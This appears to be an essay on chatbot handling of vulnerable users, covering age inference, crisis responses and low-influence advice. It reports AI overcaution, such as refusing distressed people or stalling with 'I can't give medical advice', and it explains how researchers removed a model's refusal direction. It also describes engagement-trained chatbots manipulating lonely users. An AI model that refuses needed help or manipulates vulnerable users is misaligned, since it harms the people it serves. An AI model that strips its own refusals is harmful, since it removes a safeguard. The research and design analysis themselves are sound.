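OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals behind its estimates: the account's age, the user's typical active hours, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E*, from an Australian government study, calls this kind of method age inference. It relies on behaviour and other indirect data, not an identity document or a face scan. In March 2026, The Decoder relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. The article estimated that the service had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would affect about 12 million young people.

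Age detection can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who had to supply a selfie or sometimes an official document to get out of the teenage version. OpenAI warns that its age estimate can change, so an adult may lose the adult version after using it for some time.

In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system to infer age from words alone in artificial Chinese conversations where nobody stated their age. The system has to work out who each clue is about, since a pupil, a parent or a teacher might mention homework. It also has to quote the words that support its conclusion.

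In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to AI models and asked whether the speaker was over 13. Software can also estimate age from face scans. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, published by Biometric Update, reports results from NIST, the US standards agency, including a test called Challenge 25, in which software passes only people it judges to be at least 25.

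| Method | Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's account signals, in The Decoder | About 12% | Cases known, no rate given |
| Chat text, Zhang and colleagues' system | About 10% | About 6% |
| Chat text, a similar model with simple instructions | About 12% | About 18% |
| Speech, Stewart and colleagues | 2.5% to 42.5% of answers put under-13s over 13 | Not tested |
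| Face scans, lowest error in Biometric Update | About 1.7% | Adults who look under 25 need other proof |

Half the speakers in Zhang and colleagues' test were minors, which makes the system look more dependable than it would be on most products. If only one user in ten were a minor and the error rates stayed the same, nearly four in ten of the people it flagged as minors would be adults.

Errors also cluster around the age limit. Biometric Update reports that an Australian trial found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old are much harder to tell apart than a child and a middle-aged adult. Requiring an estimated age of 21 or 25 to pass keeps out more minors but makes more young adults prove their age.

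Two findings by Stewart and colleagues show how much an age check depends on the product around the model. Google's Gemini wrongly judged children to be over 13 in only 6.1% of its answers about noisy recordings, but 67.9% of the children passed at least once in 27 attempts, so a child who can keep retrying may get through. The result also depends on how the product treats a model's refusal to answer. With one OpenAI model and short clips, 14.7% of checks let a child through if a refusal counted as "child", and 80.1% did if it counted as "adult".

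Anthropic bars minors from its app. Its classifiers flag users who say they are under 18, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A distressed 16-year-old who mentions their age may then lose access to the conversation, which is a reason to offer other help before closing the account.

### Why persuadability is harder to detect

Distress often appears in what people write. Clinicians can label it from a transcript, though they sometimes disagree, and developers can use those labels to train and test a detector. Nobody can label persuadability in the same way, because it depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot's advice. If someone turns down a loan after a chatbot advises against it, the advice may have changed their mind, or they may have been about to refuse anyway. Experiments deal with this by comparing groups, which gives an average effect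 but doesn't show whether any one person was persuaded.

Persuadability also varies with the subject, the adviser and the time of day. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a questionnaire about lasting traits predicted only small differences in persuadability. The evidence for sleep loss is stronger, but a chatbot can identify it only if the user mentions it. A late message doesn't establish sleep loss, because someone writing at one in the morning may be a nurse halfway through a shift. Bodily signals may not help either, since the heart-rate study could not show that its chatbot had detected when people were vulnerable.

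A detector of persuadability would probably measure something else, such as age, poor spelling or sadness. It would then treat some capable adults as gullible and miss some confident people who are easy to mislead.

### How records of vulnerability could be misused

A record of which users are exhausted, lonely or short of money could help a chatbot treat them carefully, but it would be just as useful to a lender choosing whom to offer a loan at one in the morning. Zhang and colleagues warn that inferring a sensitive trait from indirect language creates privacy and misuse risks. They advise against using their system's output alone to trigger serious automated action, and want people in uncertain cases to be able to appeal to a human.

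A chatbot could manipulate users without anyone planning it. If a company trained a chatbot to keep people talking and gave it notes about their loneliness, the training might reward whatever worked best on lonely people. A hacker or a future owner of the company could also obtain the notes. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack protections equivalent to US medical privacy law, and that users often cannot tell how long a company keeps what they disclose or whether it trains on it.

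A chatbot can respond to a worrying message without storing a judgement about the person who wrote it, and not storing one is the safest option. Where earlier context could save a life, OpenAI's limits on its safety summaries are a reasonable start. The summaries cover only acute danger, expire, and are not used for general personalisation. Companies could also keep such notes from advertisers and from the operators who build on their models. Even with these limits, users cannot correct notes they do not know exist.

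### Defaults for everyone and defaults that need a trigger

A triggered default protects only the people the detector finds, and the company has to examine everyone to find them. A universal default misses nobody but burdens everyone, so the choice should depend mainly on how much a protection burdens people who do not need it.

Low-influence conduct has little downside for most users. A calm, well-rested person also benefits from an honest comparison of loans, without flattery or false urgency. Persuadability is so hard to detect that it is more practical to treat everyone this way than to try to pick out the people who need it. Withholding information about suicide methods also works better as a universal rule, since a person can hide their intent behind a story or a research question.

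A conversational AI should ask about suicide only when something the user says prompts it, since the question would be out of place in reply to a request for a spreadsheet formula. An ambiguous remark can be enough, and the AI doesn't have to judge what kind of person wrote it. Alerting other people requires much stronger evidence, and preferably the user's agreement in advance.

The same choice applies to age. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, as Stewart and colleagues describe it, directs businesses within its scope either to estimate users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Protecting everyone avoids collecting selfies and documents, but it would restrict adults if the protections banned romantic role play or violent fiction. It makes more sense for protections that adults would also want, such as preventing a chatbot from pretending to be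 hurt when they leave.

No published trial seems to have compared chatbot defaults that apply to every user with defaults triggered by detection. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, where Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm and offering them all effective aftercare, instead of sorting them by predicted risk. About 16% of those patients harm themselves again within a year, so offering help to all of them wastes much less effort than it would among chatbot users. The comparison supports giving every chatbot user a careful basic standard of treatment and using detection only to add help.

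## What the default response should do

A chatbot that recognises a possible crisis can still handle it badly. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models about 3,200 posts from social media collections on suicide and self-harm. In some runs they told the model that the post contained signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and in others they provided a response protocol they had developed with clinicians. A separate model then checked each reply for 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving false information.

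Without extra help, the eight models gave replies with at least one fault to 18% to 64% of posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, depending on the model. Telling the models about the risk made four of them significantly worse and none significantly better. With the protocol alone, 2% to 5% of replies were faulty. Across all three collections of posts, the protocol significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons.

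A short, scripted reply has fewer chances to go wrong, which may explain some of this improvement. The researchers also used single posts, not conversations, and did not measure whether the replies helped anyone. But the result suggests developers should put at least as much work into the response as into the detector.

### Refusal and withdrawal

Some models refuse to talk to people who have only described how they feel. Goel and colleagues traced this partly to the mechanism that makes models refuse harmful requests. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a "refusal direction", d. They scaled d to a length of 1 and removed the part of the model's internal state, h, that lay along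 it by computing h − (h·d)d.

The two models the researchers altered in this way almost stopped refusing openly, but their replies did not improve, so training a chatbot to refuse less is not enough. One set of Reddit posts included every post that Llama 3.1 8B had refused. On that set, its refusals of all kinds fell from 34% to 0.3%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 48% to 72%. The protocol reduced both refusals and faults. The researchers also partly restored the other model's refusal mechanism while it followed the protocol. It then refused more often, but only 3.7% of its replies had a fault.

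A chatbot can also withdraw without refusing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) had 43 therapists and trainees play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a 2025 open-source model about as capable as GPT-4o mini. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one per message. The therapists marked whether each of the 829 replies named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to reach out, gave a specific resource and invited them to say more.

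Nearly every reply showed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource and only 14% invited the person to continue. As the disclosures mounted, the model made this invitation less often, and by the seventh message it was about one-sixth as likely to do so as at the start. Sentio University, where six of the study's eight authors work, calls this the reverse of clinical practice in *New Sentio Research*.

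Each message made the conversation both longer and riskier, so the experiment cannot show which caused the withdrawal. It also tested only one model, and much stronger ones have since appeared. It is mainly useful as a warning to test designers, because this model would have scored well on a test that checked only for kind words and encouragement to seek help.

### Acknowledging the person and asking what they mean

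The default response should begin by acknowledging what the person has said, in a sentence specific to their situation. This recommendation rests on clinical judgement, since no trial has isolated the effect of doing so. The wording needs care because sympathy can become agreement. "Losing your job and facing the rent in the same week is a lot" acknowledges the strain, whereas "I can see why you feel like giving up" comes close to endorsing giving up.

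If a remark could refer to suicide, the chatbot should ask directly, using the word "suicide". Randomised trials support this, though the question in those trials came from a person or a questionnaire, not a chatbot. Asking what a person means also prevents some needless refusals. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. When one user remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to ask what a person meant before refusing.

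### Staying in the conversation and offering human help

The case for staying in the conversation is indirect. Kaveladze and colleagues base their proposal for crisis support on community helpers, such as teachers, religious leaders and peers. Suicide-prevention programmes train these helpers to notice warning signs, calm a person down and connect them with support. A chatbot in this role would keep talking before and during a referral, and help the person find a feasible next step. If the person was willing, it could help them write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. It would also tell them that trained people are more reliable than it is.

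Nobody has tested this whole approach. Ajmani and colleagues provide some support, though all ten of them signed the proposal. Of the 53 people they surveyed who had used AI in a crisis, 60% said they had then taken a positive step, split fairly evenly among using a coping skill, seeking professional care and talking to someone they knew. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one person said the repetition was frustrating. The 60% is not a reliable success rate, because the survey had no comparison group and most respondents had been satisfied with the chatbot.

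Goel and colleagues' protocol allows much less. When someone expresses suicidal thoughts, it rules out coping exercises and problem-solving, and limits the reply to about 150 words that express concern, give emergency contacts and ask whether the person is safe. There is no evidence about what happens to people after either approach is used. A sensible compromise would be to keep replies short and focused on safety when someone may act soon, and to offer the fuller help once they say they are safe for now.

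The offer of human help should name a service that operates where the person lives. All nine studies of telephone helplines in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found less suicidal distress after the call, but most helpline research lacks a proper control group. Chatbots can also make mistakes when they recommend services. When Goel and colleagues told one model that posts from X, formerly Twitter, described self-harm, the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%, partly because it suggested irrelevant or unreliable services. Developers should therefore give chatbots a list of services and keep it up to date, and the chatbot should ask for the user's country if it does not know it.

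A clinician whom Tang and colleagues interviewed suggested asking the person which of two services they would be more likely to use, such as a phone line or a text line. This is only one clinician's judgement, but the question gives the person a choice and adds one sentence to the response.

### Dangerous details and false beliefs

The default should withhold information that would help someone hurt themselves, whatever reason they give for wanting it. The evidence for this is strong but indirect for chatbots, because it comes from news coverage and from restricting access to dangerous means. The chatbot should refuse only the information and continue the rest of the conversation. Some of Tang and colleagues' interviewees felt ashamed when a refusal implied that they had done something wrong, and preferred wording that attributed the refusal to the system's limits. A chatbot could say, "I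 can't help with that part, but we can talk about what happened tonight."

The chatbot should avoid agreeing with a user's false belief, which may strengthen it, or flatly contradicting it, which may end the conversation. Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are sending them messages through the street lights. The chatbot could say that this sounds frightening, that it sees no evidence the neighbours are doing it, and that flickering lights have other explanations. It could then ask whether the person has been sleeping and whether anyone is with them. In simulated tests, specific guidance on delusions made models less likely to agree with them, but the rest of this advice is based on clinical judgement.

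### Low-influence conduct

When someone is making a decision under strain, the AI should by default do little to influence the choice and suggest delaying irreversible steps. The table shows how each part of this default applies to the person with the loan offer.

| Part | What the chatbot might write | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before advice | "What would happen on Friday if the rent were late?" | Mainly judgement |
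| Options with reasons | "You could ask your landlord for two more weeks, which costs nothing to try." | Indirect evidence, which also shows that lists of options steer people |
| Stated uncertainty | "I can't tell from this whether the lender has a licence." | An experiment in which students followed an uncertain robot less, even when it was right |
| Delay of irreversible steps | "Could you leave signing it until the morning?" | Judgement, supported by experiments on lost sleep |

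Chatbots often recommend something when a person would not. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot suggested a specific amount in 63.9% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 33.3%. Part of this difference may be because people asked the chatbot for advice more often.

In a study of Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for replies that protected a user's independence, for example by asking what mattered most to them or saying that the decision was theirs. Such phrases are useful, but they do not make the rest of a reply neutral. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) shows how much a plain list can steer even experts. Clinicians chose treatment plans for six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When an AI listed some plans as options to consider, clinicians chose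 one of those plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without the AI. When the listed plans were poor, the share still rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. A chatbot should list only options it could defend, and include doing nothing when that is reasonable.

A balanced conversation can also change what people care about. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave personal goals, such as success, 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight relative to social ones.

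This shift had almost disappeared by the next task, and people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities had changed. Waiting overnight may therefore give the chatbot's influence time to fade, as well as letting a tired person rest.

### A layoff and a friend's investment scheme

Imagine that a user lost their job this morning. A friend has offered them a place in an investment group that pays 3% a month, but they must join tonight. The user wants to put in their savings of £20,000 and asks how to raise the transfer limit on their bank account.

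A poor reply might begin, "I'm so sorry about your job! Taking charge of your money is a great way to turn today around," and then explain the bank's settings. It answers the question, but it also praises the plan and supplies a new reason to go ahead. Refusing to discuss investments would be poor too, because the user would have only the friend's account of the scheme. A better reply might be:

> I'm sorry, that's a hard thing to deal with today. You can usually raise the limit in your bank's app, and I can help with that, but I'd wait at least until tomorrow because a transfer like this can be very hard to reverse. 3% a month is about 43% a year, and a promise of returns that high with a deadline tonight is a common sign of fraud, even if your friend sincerely believes in it. I can't tell whether this offer is genuine. You could ask for the details in writing and check the firm with the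 financial regulator, or leave your savings where they are while you look for work. Do you know who would hold the money, and how soon you might need it back?

This reply suggests waiting because the money may be impossible to recover, which would also be true for a calm person. It does not assume that the layoff has made the user gullible, since the stress experiments would not support that. It leaves out the option of investing a small amount because listing a bad option makes people more likely to choose it. It doesn't mention suicide because nothing in the message hints at it.

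If the user reads this and still wants to raise the limit, the chatbot should warn them once that they could lose everything they send, then explain how to raise it, because the savings are theirs and they now have the facts they need to decide.

### A remark about not wanting to be here

Suppose someone asks for help writing a message to swap their Saturday shift and adds, "Honestly, I just don't want to be here any more." They could mean that they no longer want to be in the job, in the town or alive.

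One poor reply would be a cheerful message to the manager that ignores the remark. Another would be, "It sounds like you're going through a difficult time. I can't help with this, but please contact a crisis helpline." This assumes the most serious meaning without checking it, and leaves the person without the message they asked for. A better reply might be:

> That sounds like more than one bad shift. When you say you don't want to be here, do you mean the job, or are you having thoughts of suicide? You can tell me either way. Here's the message in the meantime: "Hi Sam, could anyone swap my Saturday shift for one next week? I'm happy to do an early."

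Under Goel and colleagues' protocol, the model must silently choose a level of risk before it replies. When a remark is this unclear, the model should ask what the user meant, because the user knows this much better than the model does. If it drafts the message in the same reply, someone who only dislikes their job loses a few seconds. But if the user had asked for help with a farewell letter, the model should wait for the answer before writing anything.

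If the person says they meant the job, the chatbot should accept this and carry on, but watch for later signs of suicidal thinking. If they say they are thinking about suicide, it should ask whether they might act on the thoughts tonight and whether they have anything dangerous within reach. Someone in immediate danger needs emergency services and another person with them. Otherwise, the chatbot can ask who the person could tell tonight, offer a local phone or text crisis service, and ask what might stop them from using it.

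If they ignore the question, the chatbot could mention once where to find help and leave the subject open.

### If the user may be 15

The person with the Saturday shift might also mention a maths test on Monday. This makes it more likely that they are a school pupil, but they could be a teacher or an adult student. The chatbot does not have to know which is true before it changes how it responds.

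With a young user, the chatbot should still ask directly about suicide, since a trial in American high schools found no sign that asking does harm. It should try to involve a trusted adult sooner than it would with an adult user, and ask who that is instead of assuming it is a parent. It should offer a service for young people and avoid promising to keep a secret. It can be kind without claiming to love or miss the user. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents, and want stricter safeguards and less freedom of choice for younger children.

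Someone who is calmer by the end of a conversation may still be in danger. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports on 1,656 young people who called a Chinese suicide hotline. Over the next year, 16.8% reported a suicidal act. Those whose distress and suicidal intent eased in the short term had a lower risk, though they may have been less unwell to begin with. The chatbot should therefore help a young person decide whom they will speak to the next day, even if they already feel better.

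The investment case would change more. If the user might be 15, the chatbot should tell them plainly not to send any money until an adult they trust has seen the offer, and should not explain how to raise the limit. This is more directive than low-influence conduct, but the possible loss is large and the advice is easy to follow. A user who turns out to be 30 can still find the setting in their bank's app.

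### Whether this is paternalistic

An adult who asks a chatbot a practical question may resent getting questions back. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said he felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he obviously knew he could. The professionals in their survey rated refusals slightly more helpful than users did (4.07 versus 3.64 on a seven-point scale). Most of the professionals they interviewed supported referring people to human care, though some acknowledged that it could feel like abandonment.

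The default avoids much of this problem because the chatbot rarely refuses. It gives adults facts they can use, suggests a delay once, and leaves the decision to them. Developers would also apply the default to everyone, so no user would be singled out for careful treatment because a system had classified them as incapable. Suggesting that someone wait until morning is still an attempt to influence them, but it is acceptable because the chatbot does it openly, gives a reason, and lets the user ignore the suggestion.

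When an adult asks a chatbot "What would you do?", it should usually answer, giving its reasons and its doubts. Withholding advice is not always more respectful than giving it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser whose advice was always sound. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on randomly chosen decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable then accepted more of the advice they did get, while those who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less, so the people who most needed good advice may have lost out.

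### Whether staying engaged breeds dependence

There is some evidence for this worry. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences for emotional support shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In separate experiments, one five-minute conversation made people more willing to choose AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human.

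Longer use may affect people's lives as well as their preferences. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, seemingly because these users had less contact with other people. But the study was not randomised, and most of the original users did not return. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people.

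This research is about daily habits, and it would be a mistake to abandon someone in a crisis to prevent a gradual change in their preferences. Some people also have few alternatives. A disabled woman told Tang and colleagues that losing ChatGPT would not fill her social calendar and would only leave her lonelier.

The risk is greater when a user comes back every night, so the chatbot should keep trying to involve other people. It could ask who else knows, help the user write to a friend, and ask the next evening whether the friend has replied. It should avoid phrases such as "I'll always be here for you", which present it as a substitute for other people.

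*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), which draws on the same 28-day study, proposes requiring companies to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, and to exclude emotional conversations from their measures of engagement. The second rule seems safer because users would not see it, whereas a notice that appears just after someone has confided in a chatbot might feel like a rebuff.

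### Whether a chatbot that avoids persuading can counter hopelessness or delusion

A chatbot that limits its influence can still correct a false claim with evidence, as in the conversations about conspiracy theories. "Nothing will ever get better" is harder to answer, because it is partly a prediction and partly a feeling. The chatbot can say that it does not share the prediction and ask whether things have ever been slightly easier to bear. This resembles motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing.

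Even trained people often cannot relieve hopelessness in one conversation. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a study in which suicidal urgency fell in 16% of helpline users, did not change in 76% and seemed to get worse in 8%. A chatbot should therefore not keep arguing until the person sounds more cheerful, but it can still help them get through the night and reach someone the next day. It should not keep arguing against a delusion either, because a person may agree to sleep, call a relative or see a doctor while still believing it.

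A chatbot should normally limit its influence on users, but when someone may soon act on a wish to die or on a delusion, it should try to persuade them to get human help. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also make this exception for acute crises. Kaveladze and colleagues would have the chatbot recommend emergency care where appropriate, even if the person objects.

The default response should give only true reasons for seeking help. Goel and colleagues' protocol forbids a model from promising confidentiality or a particular outcome, or claiming that it has contacted anyone. A person who agrees to call a helpline because of a false promise might not ask for help again.
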